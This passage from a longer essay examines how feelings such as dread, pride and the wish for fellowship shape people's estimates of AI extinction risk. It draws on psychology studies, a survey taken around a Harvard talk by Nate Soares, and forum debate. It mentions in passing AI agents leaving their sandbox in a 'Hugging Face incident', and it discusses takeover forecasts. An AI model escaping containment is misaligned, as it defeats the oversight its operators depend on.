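Feelings about a technology can distort judgements of its usefulness as well as its danger. When researchers ask people to rate many technologies, people tend to rate the ones they consider risky as less useful. In reality, riskier technologies are probably more useful on average, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, while useful things may be safe or dangerous. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both ratings on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect" is psychologists' word for such feelings).

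In their first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and roller blades. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. The researchers expected these students, who had little time to weigh pros and cons, to rely more on feeling and so to show a stronger negative link between risk and benefit. Across students, the correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 for the hurried group and −0.12 for the rest. Within each student's own ratings, the difference between the groups was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only bordered on statistical significance.

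The second study changed what people knew by giving them a text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. The researchers then checked whether participants also changed their rating of the one the text didn't mention. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who read about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives.

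| What the text claimed | Rating that the text did not mention | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The affect heuristic predicts the first three results but not the fourth, since a less useful technology should have come to seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues call the replication a success apart from this case, and note that the original study seems to have had the same exception.

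They also stress that neither study shows that feelings caused the changes. Participants might have heard "risky" as a synonym for "bad" and "beneficial" as a synonym for "good", or they might have worked out a balance of risk and benefit and reported it twice. Whatever the cause, people changed their minds about something they had been told nothing about, and they had no obvious motive for thinking natural gas less useful.

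We can notice this pattern in the dispute over AI. Christiano argues that AI is dangerous partly because it is becoming so capable, so someone who accepts his argument should tend to think AI both useful and dangerous. A person who says that AI is a useless fad and also that it will soon take over the world may just dislike it. People who like AI show the same pattern when, for example, they find a chatbot helpful at work and conclude that its successors will be safe.

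### Vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

People can also have a sensible estimate of a probability and then ignore it. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss of 20 dollars. The median answer was 1 dollar when the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and 18 dollars when it was 99 per cent. Other participants were asked how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. Their median answer was 7 dollars at 1 per cent and 10 dollars at 99 per cent, an increase of less than half for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

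In his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong feelings lead people to focus on a bad outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a small cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median answer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks.

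The evidence for this finding is also mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also offered people a choice between 50 dollars and a kiss from their favourite film star. About a third chose the kiss when they were certain to get their choice, and about two thirds did when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this choice with more than 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a replication project, and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The replication did not directly test the results about shocks, but those have another possible explanation. People can easily work out 1 per cent of 20 dollars, but few know how much avoiding a shock is worth to them, so it is harder for them to put a value on avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one.

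If people do neglect probability, they are likely to do so in a debate about extinction. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, and a listener may feel much the same dread whether the speaker puts the chance at 1 per cent or 20. Conversely, people who picture nothing when they hear a bland phrase like "loss of control" may treat a 10 per cent chance of it as zero.

### What emotions can get right

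In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the Dutch philosopher of technology Sabine Roeser argues that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear are a way of perceiving what matters morally about a risk, and that people who set them aside would judge risks worse. She thinks that treating feelings only as a source of error, as the discussion so far has done, misunderstands them.

Suppose skiing and a factory each kill ten people a year. The skiers know the dangers and enjoy the sport, but the factory kills villagers downstream who never agreed to the danger and get nothing from what it makes. An analyst who only counts deaths would rate the two as equal, but most people are rightly indignant about the factory. Their indignation responds to consent and fairness, which the count leaves out. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead people, but argues that the senses can too, and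 that people correct both by reflecting. She thinks emotions can help with the correction, as when sympathy for others checks a selfish fear.

Roeser's argument applies fairly well to AI. A few companies are building systems that their own leaders have called dangerous, and most of the people who would bear the harm have had no say. Someone who is angry about this has noticed a real wrong, and would have good reason to be angry even if the chance of disaster were 1 per cent. But the anger is about whether the risk is acceptable. It isn't evidence of whether the chance is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, unless the wrong that caused it is also a clue to the size of the risk. If a company hid its test results, for instance, people would have reason both to be angry and to suspect that the results were bad.

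Dan Kahan, one of the researchers behind the skin-cream experiment, defends emotion on different grounds. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), he argues that people's fears express what a danger means in light of their values, and he rejects the view that frightened people are simply bad at weighing costs and benefits. A person who distrusts concentrated wealth may fear nuclear power partly because of who owns the reactors, while someone who admires enterprise may be proud of the same reactors. If Kahan is right, giving either of them better accident statistics will do little to change how they feel, because their feelings did not come from a mistake about statistics.

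This is a good reason not to treat other people's fear as stupidity, but it is not a good reason to trust their numbers. If someone's "30 per cent" mainly expresses how they feel about technology companies, a listener learns little from it about how likely a takeover is. The same goes for a "zero" that expresses admiration for engineers. A feeling can accurately express a person's values and still lead them to a false belief. Kahan himself later took the gun-ban results as a sign that values distort how people read figures.

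### Why false alarms can be good policy

Another argument in defence of fear comes from evolution. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolutionary origins of emotions, compares fear to a smoke detector. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire. In *The Smoke Detector Principle* (2001), he argued that natural selection should likewise have produced protective responses, such as fear and nausea, that often occur when nothing is wrong, because a false alarm usually does far less harm than a missed danger.

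Suppose a house catches fire on one night in 10,000. Its alarm sounds on 99 per cent of nights with a fire and, because of toast and steam, on 2 per cent of nights without one. In a million nights there would be 100 fires, and the alarm would sound for 99 of them. It would also sound on 19,998 of the other nights. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a fire is 99 in 20,097, or about 1 in 200.

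Should the owner get up? The rule is to act when

probability of harm × size of the harm that acting would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose the owner values the sleep lost by getting up at £50, and sleeping through a fire would cost £100,000. Staying in bed then has an expected cost of about £490, so the owner should get up every time, even though about 199 in 200 alarms are false. Getting up is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 2,000.

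The size of the loss affects what the owner should do but not how likely a fire is. If the house were worth ten times as much, it would make sense to get up for a 1 in 20,000 chance of fire, but an alarm would still mean a fire only about once in 200 times. A detector set to sound too often rather than miss a fire gives weaker evidence each time it sounds. If the owner's alarm instead caught every fire but also sounded on 10 per cent of ordinary nights, the owner should still get up, but the chance of a fire when it sounded would be only about 1 in 1,000.

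People on both sides of the AI dispute can get this wrong. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent may have good reason to support expensive precautions, but it would be a mistake for them to argue that catastrophe must be likely because so much caution is justified. They would be counting the size of the harm twice, once in deciding what to do and once in estimating the probability. On the other side, a long run of false alarms does not show that Valentine's parents were right to shrug off each new warning, because the owner of a good smoke detector should expect such a run too.

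The calculation also depends on false alarms doing little harm. Getting out of bed is a small inconvenience, but halting AI development could delay new medicines for years, and long alarm can harm people in the ways that Valentine described. There is also little reason to think that human fear is set at the right level for this danger, because natural selection adjusted it to predators, infections and hostile neighbours.

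### When a feeling counts as evidence

A feeling is evidence of danger only to the extent that it would have been different if the danger had been different, which is what the likelihood ratio measures.

A mountain guide might feel uneasy on 60 of every 100 slopes that are about to avalanche and on 5 of every 100 that are safe. The guide's unease is then 12 times as likely on a dangerous slope as on a safe one. If 2 per cent of slopes are dangerous on a given day, the guide's unease about a slope raises the chance that it is dangerous to about 20 per cent, and the party should probably turn back, even if the guide can't say what is wrong. A nervous beginner might feel uneasy on 90 of every 100 slopes of either kind. The beginner's fear may be stronger than the guide's and entirely sincere, but the chance stays at 2 per cent because the fear is equally likely on safe and dangerous slopes.

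The same test applies to calm. If the guide is relaxed on a slope, that is mild evidence that the slope is safe, but the same calm in someone who has never felt afraid on a mountain would be no evidence.

Incidental emotion fails the test, since the mood left by a bad night's sleep would have been the same whatever AI systems were doing. Integral emotion can fail it too. In the experiment with shocks, people were willing to pay almost as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock as a 99 per cent chance. If their dread was just as insensitive to the odds, it was a response to what a shock is like and carried almost no information about whether one was coming.

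A feeling can also depend on the danger and still add no new evidence. If the guide mentions a crack in the snow and then says the crack makes them uneasy, the party has one piece of evidence, not two. Likewise, someone who is both persuaded and frightened by Christiano's argument about training should not count the fear as further support for the argument.

Mountain guides see which slopes slide and which hold, so we can check how well their unease predicts avalanches. Nobody has a comparable record for feelings about an AI takeover. A person can still ask what prompted the feeling, and whether it would have eased if, for example, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had stayed inside their sandbox. Tracing a feeling to its source requires separate methods, and even a clear answer may not show whether the belief is true.

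### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

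*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that the audience answered both before and after the event. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People may have learned something, or an hour of hearing about extinction may have changed how the question felt.

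The change was smaller than the medians suggest. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median could only stay at 50 or jump to 70. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people with matched surveys, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, but this compares a real upward tendency with chance. It isn't evidence about whether the tendency came from reasons or from mood, or about whether AI is dangerous.

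The most informative part of the study is its comparison of newcomers with people who knew the subject.

| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number of people | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

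Either learning or an emotional frame could explain this, since newcomers had the most to learn and people who have thought about a question for years are harder to sway in an hour. The estimates people gave before the talk are weak evidence against pure learning. People who already knew the arguments started about as high as people who did not, but if hearing the arguments is a good reason to go up by 12 points, they should have started higher. After the talk, the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the experts. This evidence is weak because the groups are small, experts have also heard more counterarguments, and people who knew little about the subject but came to a talk with that title may have been worried already.

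Kestin and Soares also emphasize that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of belief updating. This result doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a strong mood can also make people feel more certain. In the lift experiment, anxiety gave the patients no new information, yet they still saw more danger.

A few features of the event support the view that people learned from it. Kestin put objections to the speaker, the survey was anonymous, and people had an hour to think instead of five seconds. But there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the survey did not ask what people felt or which arguments had moved them. People answered straight after the event, when any mood would have been at its strongest. Kestin and Soares mention that the audience may have felt pressure to agree, and Soares was both the speaker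 and one of the researchers. The same doubt would apply if LeCun had spoken instead and the median had fallen to 30 per cent.

A better design would vary the arguments and the emotional tone separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to a vivid or a dry talk, and give half of each audience sound arguments and the other half arguments with a serious flaw that a careful listener could spot. If people were learning from the arguments, the sound ones should persuade them more than the flawed ones, and the tone should matter little. If the tone were persuading them, the vivid talk should be about as persuasive with flawed arguments as with sound ones. A second survey a month later would help show whether the change in views outlasted the mood.

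## The needs that alarm or calm could serve

Some people have been alarmed about AI for twenty years, and others have been calm about it for just as long. A passing mood, such as the unease a talk may cause for an evening, can't explain that. But a belief might last if it keeps giving people something they need, such as company or an excuse to put off unpleasant tasks.

People usually suggest such needs to explain the other side's beliefs. One reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested one for each side: people who expect doom may want a way to deal with their own mortality, and people who don't may be biased against imagining change. The reader thought this was a poor way to find out the truth about AI, but researchers could still test the suggestions as hypotheses about people. They would have to specify what a person gains from the belief, and predict something we wouldn't see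 if the person had simply followed the evidence. For alarm, the gain would also have to outweigh the comfort of disbelief, because Engelmann and colleagues found that people tend to disbelieve in a threat they dread.

### Early distress that seeks an answer

Valentine's own hypothesis starts with a distressed baby whom nobody holds. The baby is too young to have any idea of a mother, other people or time, so it can't remember the pain as something that happened, and the pain becomes part of how the world looks. Babies cry to be picked up. As an adult, the person still wants to be held but no longer cries. Instead, without noticing, they see the world as horrifying and use an adult's intelligence to make other people see the horror too.

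When such people meet, they tell each other how terrible things are, and each feels a little heard. But nobody has comforted them, so next time they have to make things sound worse. Valentine thinks they can't easily catch themselves doing this, because the pain has shaped the outlook they would use to notice it.

Valentine had experienced something similar at a retreat in about 2015, while explaining to a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator didn't follow all of it, but said that Valentine seemed upset and offered a hug. Valentine cried and felt better, without learning anything about how to reduce the risk.

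"I'm not picky about the details here," Valentine wrote, and added that this might not be what was happening on LessWrong at all. In replies to readers, Valentine explained that the trauma story was one example of how frightening forecasts spread partly because they are frightening, which could happen without any trauma. One reader, who thought many well-informed people expected the critical period to fall between 2032 and 2037, agreed that forecasts of very early dates were getting too much of the coverage. Someone who mostly reads what other people pass on would then see a skewed sample, even if every forecaster were calm and honest.

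If Valentine is right, the sense of danger should keep growing whatever happens. A friend of Valentine's compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Forecast dates should also turn out too early on average, although Valentine considered this a slow and noisy test.

Another reader suggested looking at what people choose to talk about now. This reader thought that when advanced AI will arrive is an exciting topic but matters less for planning than its popularity implies, while research into how models work internally is useful but stirs few feelings. The reader therefore expected people with an emotional need to spend too much time on dates, and guessed that most people in AI safety fitted this description while a separate group did not. Valentine had the same impression. Neither of them counted anyone, and people could reasonably disagree about how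 much dates matter.

At least one prominent forecaster doesn't fit this explanation. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes very fast AI progress and was one of the reasons Valentine chose 2028 for a review. One of its authors replied that the forecast had been sincere, that their expected date had since moved back by about a year, and that seeing it recede had been "really nice, psychologically". Someone who needed the alarm should have been reluctant to push the date back, and shouldn't have enjoyed it.

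The trauma story has weaker support than the broader idea. One reader claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet expected advanced AI much later than most of them did. Valentine counted this as only slight evidence against the hypothesis, because most traumas don't make people fear AI, just as most don't make people alcoholics. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis now requires a particular kind of trauma as well as particular habits and opportunities, so it predicts less.

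Another reader found it implausible that childhood trauma had distorted the judgement of so many accomplished researchers on this question but not on questions where others could check their answers. This is less strange than it sounds, because wishes and feelings influence judgement most where nobody can check the answers. Still, Valentine offered no evidence that alarmed people had harder infancies than calm ones.

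### Fear of death

If Valentine's father was right about projected fear of death, the people who fear death most should be the most ready to believe in extinction. Some people recognise this in themselves. One reader of an earlier post by Valentine had spent their teens and twenties worrying about nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually decided that the worry came from not wanting to die.

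But fear of death could also give people a motive not to believe in extinction. According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by belonging to something that will outlast them, such as a family or a nation. Extinction would take away that comfort because those groups would end too.

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reported five studies that fit this better than they fit the father's theory. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who did not. This makes sense if the believers didn't need humanity to survive to feel that part of them would. In the other three, believers became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end after they were led to think about symbolic immortality, meaning the ways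 a person lives on through what they leave behind. From these results, we would expect fear of death to make people without religious belief calmer about extinction.

The theory behind these studies is itself in some doubt. In its standard experiment, people who have just written about their own death become more favourable towards those who share their worldview. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a 1994 version in which reminders of death had strengthened Americans' preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. They tested more than 1,500 people in many laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, even when the original researchers had helped to design the procedure. Defenders of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. Until that dispute is settled, fear of death is a shaky explanation for alarm or calm.

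### Significance, company and chores

A third suggestion is that people want their lives to matter on the largest scale. One mathematician and computer scientist, who had once planned to work on AI safety, thought that skills in maths and computing already brought money, enjoyment and respect, leaving only cosmic significance to want. If AI might destroy everything and mathematicians might prevent it, their work could decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness. The mathematician concluded that these were ideal conditions for motivated reasoning, and became much more sceptical about the risk.

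A person who wants significance needs the danger to be great and needs to be able to do something about it. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people will exaggerate both the danger and their own influence. This fits someone who believes their research group could save the world, but not someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain whatever they do, unless seeing the truth before everyone else is enough to satisfy their need for significance.

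Alarm could also serve a need for fellowship. One reader of the 2028 post compared people who worry about AI to people "huddling around the fire" on a dark night. Someone whose beliefs and work differ from most people's has fewer people to share a life with, and so values the few who agree. The reader thought that the community had lost its shared hopes for the future, a loss Valentine also lamented, and that worrying together about an early date had partly replaced them. When the reader pointed this out, people usually agreed, then went back to talking as though only the arguments had persuaded them. Another reader suspected that people enjoyed belonging to a specially enlightened group.

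If fellowship affects how alarmed people are, their alarm should grow after they join a worried group and fade after they move away from it, even if they read the same news. However, people also hear more arguments when they join a group, so a study would have to separate the effect of fellowship from the effect of the arguments, perhaps by following people who lost touch with the group but kept reading its work.

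For decades, the most famous evidence that a group can keep a doomsday belief alive was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. One reader recommended it to Valentine as uncannily familiar. The book describes a small group whose leader predicted a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucer. When no flood came, according to the book, members who had waited together became more committed and began to seek converts. Thomas Kelly studied newly available archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and concluded that the group broke up, that its leader recanted, and that the undercover researchers had influenced events. The story should no longer count as evidence about what happens to worried groups when their predictions fail.

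Nate Showell, another LessWrong reader, thought many people were attracted to the idea of apocalypse because it let them avoid small, unpleasant tasks that they could do, a more ordinary reason than trauma. Overdue bills and dirty dishes hardly matter if the world is about to end, and people can feel brave for facing that instead. Showell made the same point about people who blame everything on capitalism or the decline of civilisation.

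Valentine had heard people in the community say that there was no point in saving for retirement. We might expect this if Showell's explanation is right, but someone who had reached the same forecast by following the evidence might also stop saving, so this hardly favours the explanation. A better sign would be neglecting tasks that matter even if the person's forecast is right, such as paying this month's rent. The explanation clearly fails for some people. One reader had worked 50 to 70 hours a week building up the community's institutions, and expected to work about as hard if the forecast date moved five years closer or fifteen years further away.

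### Alarm as an addiction

In the same earlier post, Valentine had compared some people's preoccupation with AI to alcoholism. In this account, a drinker has a feeling they can't stand. Alcohol numbs it without removing the cause, so the feeling returns and the person drinks again, until drinking becomes automatic. In Valentine's view, some people use thinking the same way. They feel a terror that has little to do with AI and escape it by spending hours on forecasts and strategy, which keep their attention off what is happening in their bodies.

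The escape can also be thrilling. Valentine once felt that even how a rationality workshop handled its rubbish could affect whether humanity survived. At other times the excitement gave way to despair, and Valentine came close to severe depression and suicide. Valentine uses "getting sober" to mean noticing the fear and staying with it, a few seconds at a time, until the urge to escape fades.

Valentine predicted that people who stopped thinking about AI would feel worse at first, as drinkers do when they stop drinking. Someone whose worry came from the evidence alone should find a break restful, or at least no worse than the work. But anyone who stops an absorbing activity may feel restless, so a good test would compare people taking a break from AI with people taking a break from something equally absorbing but less frightening. One reader also doubted the theory of addiction, and thought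 that habit and physical dependence explain most of it without an underlying unbearable feeling.

Valentine proposed a sign that people could look for in themselves. If your heart is pounding but nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect whether you survive, your body's reaction is mistaken. A reader objected with the example of someone locked in a room without water, who will die in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 possibilities at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. No particular minute is decisive, but the person is in real danger and should start at once. Another reader answered that panic still wouldn't help open the door. Both points are sound, since a pounding heart can be the wrong response to a real danger, and Valentine had said that the AI risk might be real.

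Many readers recognised themselves in the description. One said it was a lot like how they used to live and that the advice would have helped them enormously, although they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had spent a lot of time on AI strategy as escapism, and found that learning to stop was an important step towards making progress on the problem.

Other readers didn't feel this way but expected catastrophe anyway. One wrote that their inner experience was not like this, "Not even a little", but still thought advanced AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A second agreed, and said they would much rather build new things than prevent disasters. A third had tried picturing the end of the world to check whether they really believed in the risk, and felt calm sadness instead of panic. Some anxious people also weren't worried about AI. One reader of the 2028 post had a lifelong anxiety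 disorder and thought things would probably turn out well.

Readers who choose to comment are a poor sample, so we can't tell from them how common each type is. Their comments do show that not everyone who expects catastrophe is in terror, but old distress could still make people more likely to become alarmed. Suppose that 30 per cent of people have such distress, and that it doubles their chance of becoming alarmed about AI. About 46 per cent of alarmed people would then have it, compared with 30 per cent of people in general. The other 54 per cent of alarmed people could truthfully say that the description didn't fit them.

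### What calm can protect

Calm can also serve a need, because a scientist who has spent decades on AI has a strong reason to hope that the work is good for the world. Yoshua Bengio described his own case in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). The BBC had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied that he had never said so, but had been trying to describe a psychological challenge. He hoped his experience might help explain why leading researchers who were generally rational and shared humanist values disagreed so strongly about the risk.

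Bengio wrote that for most of his career he had not thought about the harmful uses of his research, which seemed a beautiful pursuit of knowledge, mostly detached from society. He now thought he had been "wrong and short-sighted" and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He told *TIME* in 2023 that after he tried ChatGPT, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He said it was very hard to realise that work he had thought would be great for humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

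The account supports the idea that pride can keep people calm, but doesn't prove it. Bengio also said that his field's results had seemed very far from human abilities, which was a reasonable ground for calm at the time. Someone with no pride at stake might also have changed their mind when ChatGPT appeared. The months of adjustment are stronger evidence of pride, although people may also need months to rethink a career for practical reasons. Bengio and the mathematician who had once planned to work on AI safety were both describing views they had since rejected, and people may be too ready to find bad reasons for beliefs they have given up.

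Pride can also favour alarm. Researchers who believe they helped create the most dangerous technology in history must also believe their work was extremely important.

The need for income can also favor calm. A manager at an AI company who expects the next product to pay for a house and her daughter's education may look harder for flaws in a report about extinction than in one about medical benefits. If she worries in private but tells journalists that everything is under control, she is protecting her job through what she says, and her beliefs may still be accurate.

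If income keeps people calm, those who are paid to develop AI should worry less than people who know as much but earn their living elsewhere. Such a difference would be hard to interpret, because people who are already worried may avoid those jobs or leave them. Some company leaders warn about their own products, so a financial stake doesn't reliably make people say reassuring things. A warning can also suggest to investors that the product is powerful. And people who work for AI safety organisations may lose their salaries if donors stop worrying.

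The wish for a normal life probably affects far more people than income or professional pride does. One organiser in the rationalist community talked to at least a couple of hundred people as they came to take extreme AI scenarios seriously, and saw some of them lose the ability to rest or enjoy a day at the beach. Buying a hot chocolate became a moral problem, because the money might have helped to save the world. Others have wondered whether it is right to have children. Anyone who sees a friend go through this has a motive to find the arguments unconvincing. One reader of the 2028 post noticed that they were naturally inclined to relax, and had to keep checking whether they had been wrong to be optimistic whenever OpenAI announced something.

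If this hypothesis is right, people should doubt the risk most when believing in it would mean giving up the most, for example when they are about to start a family. They should also accept it more readily if they learn that doing so wouldn't require them to give anything up. Researchers could test the second prediction by giving two groups the same argument and telling only one of them that experts recommend no change to their daily lives. Laboratory findings on wishful thinking make this the best supported of the motives for calm, though they didn't come from studies of AI.

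People may also dismiss a warning because they dislike the people who give it. Valentine had heard members of the community call outsiders "normies" or "NPCs" (computer-controlled video game characters), and asked them to consider dropping both words. An outsider who has encountered that attitude may be glad to find a reason why such people are wrong. Others hear the warning from a very emotional stranger online and group it with every other prediction of doom. LeCun's remarks about paranoia and delusion show that he thinks poorly of some of the people who warn, but not whether he formed that opinion before or after he judged their arguments.

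Researchers could fairly easily test whether disliking someone biases people against that person's argument. They could give people the same argument and attribute it to someone they like or someone they dislike. The two sources should be equally expert, because a weaker response to the disliked one wouldn't prove bias if people had reason to think that person less reliable. Dislike can also sustain alarm, as when someone who despises technology billionaires enjoys thinking that their products are monstrous.

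Calm can also meet a need to belong. A young researcher who hears two admired colleagues dismiss the risk may cut the slides about it from her talk and later decide that she never found those slides convincing.

### A survey of end-of-the-world beliefs

The largest relevant study, *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), is about the end of the world in general. Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

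The questionnaire had 25 items covering five aspects of a person's beliefs. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it. StudyFinds reported in *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) that these measures included spending 10 per cent of GDP, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

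| What people believed about the end of the world | How they tended to respond to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more severe |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported less extreme action |
| They have some personal control over it | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |
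| It will turn out to be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

Apocalyptic beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they could tolerate. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, which is substantial for a survey of attitudes. The links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, as Petrova (2026) explained in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*.

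StudyFinds reports that, in the survey, beliefs about the end of the world were distinct from anxiety about death, so someone's fear of dying is not a good guide to what they believe. That counts somewhat against the example of Valentine's father, though fear of death might still be one cause among several.

The results on action seem to conflict with Showell's idea that apocalypse is an excuse to do nothing. Discussing *Apocalypse now?* with UC Irvine, Billet said that people who expected the end soon "care deeply" about the future. But the results don't rule out Showell's idea, because it was about chores like washing the dishes, which a person who supports martial law might still neglect.

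The evidence is most encouraging for the hypothesis about significance. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia after it, can tolerate threats that distress others. He thought there was evidence that such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world. Some people who worry about AI also hope it will bring an extraordinarily good future if humanity survives, so they might get similar comfort.

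But the survey can't show that anyone believes in the end of the world because the belief is comforting. It measured beliefs and attitudes only once, and some other trait may cause both. Only about 280 people would have answered the questions about technological risk, which covered disinformation as well as AI. The typical person who expects the end soon may be thinking of scripture, and religious people thought the end was nearer than people with no religion did.

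### Tests on people worried about AI

Nobody appears to have tested directly for any of these needs in people who worry about AI or in people who dismiss the risk. The studies by Lifshin and by Billet used other participants, and nearly all the evidence specific to AI comes from people describing themselves or guessing about others.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points on which each disagreement depended. About 40 per cent of these points were claims about causes, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent concerned current facts, and only 11 per cent concerned values.

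One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the speakers argue as they do, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. Still, the results show where motives could influence people's views. Nobody can look up how fast AI will improve in the next decade, so someone who wants to be calm or alarmed can choose a forecast to suit. But honest people would also disagree most about forecasts, so finding the most disagreement there is about equally likely with or without such motives.

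One reader of Valentine's post suggested testing the motives with a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate readings from a smartwatch, and following people as they changed their minds. If alarm meets a need, some people should feel better once they are convinced of the danger, and some should feel a loss when they stop believing in it. Just comparing worried people with everyone else would not help much, because a danger can make people miserable whether or not they need to believe in it. The reader also proposed checking whether people who started exercising or meditating felt better and became less likely to believe in the risk. Valentine loved the idea but felt poorly suited to carry it out, and offered to help anyone who would, but nobody in the discussion accepted.

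## What an emotional cause shows about whether a belief is true

Suppose one study found that people who warn about AI catastrophe often feel better once they believe in it, and miss the belief if they lose it, and another found much the same in people who are sure that AI is harmless. We would have learned something about both groups, but not obviously anything about AI. Philosophers have long argued over similar cases, mostly in disputes about religion and morality. Their work suggests that an emotional cause hardly ever shows that a belief is false, but can remove some of the grounds for holding it.

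### Two mistakes about causes

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane illustrates it with Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease gave Marx his ideas about alienation, the estrangement of workers from their work and from each other. Even if it did, anyone who wants to reject those ideas has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave for them.

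It is a fallacy to conclude that a belief is false just because fear produced it, or true just because a calm person reached it. But it is sometimes reasonable to take a belief's origin into account. If a friend chose what to believe about AI by flipping a coin, you would be right to stop relying on the friend's opinion, even though it might be true.

C. S. Lewis described a related habit, which he called Bulverism, in an essay from the early 1940s. A critic assumes without discussion that an opponent is wrong, and then explains how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis named the habit after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose father was arguing, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone. Lewis wanted critics to show that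 there was a mistake before they explained it, though he didn't object to the explaining itself.

In a passage that a reader quotes on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis adds that every belief has causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Bulverists treat their own beliefs as based on reasons and their opponents' beliefs as merely caused. LeCun's remarks about paranoia and delusion come close to Bulverism, as do replies to him that mention only his company.

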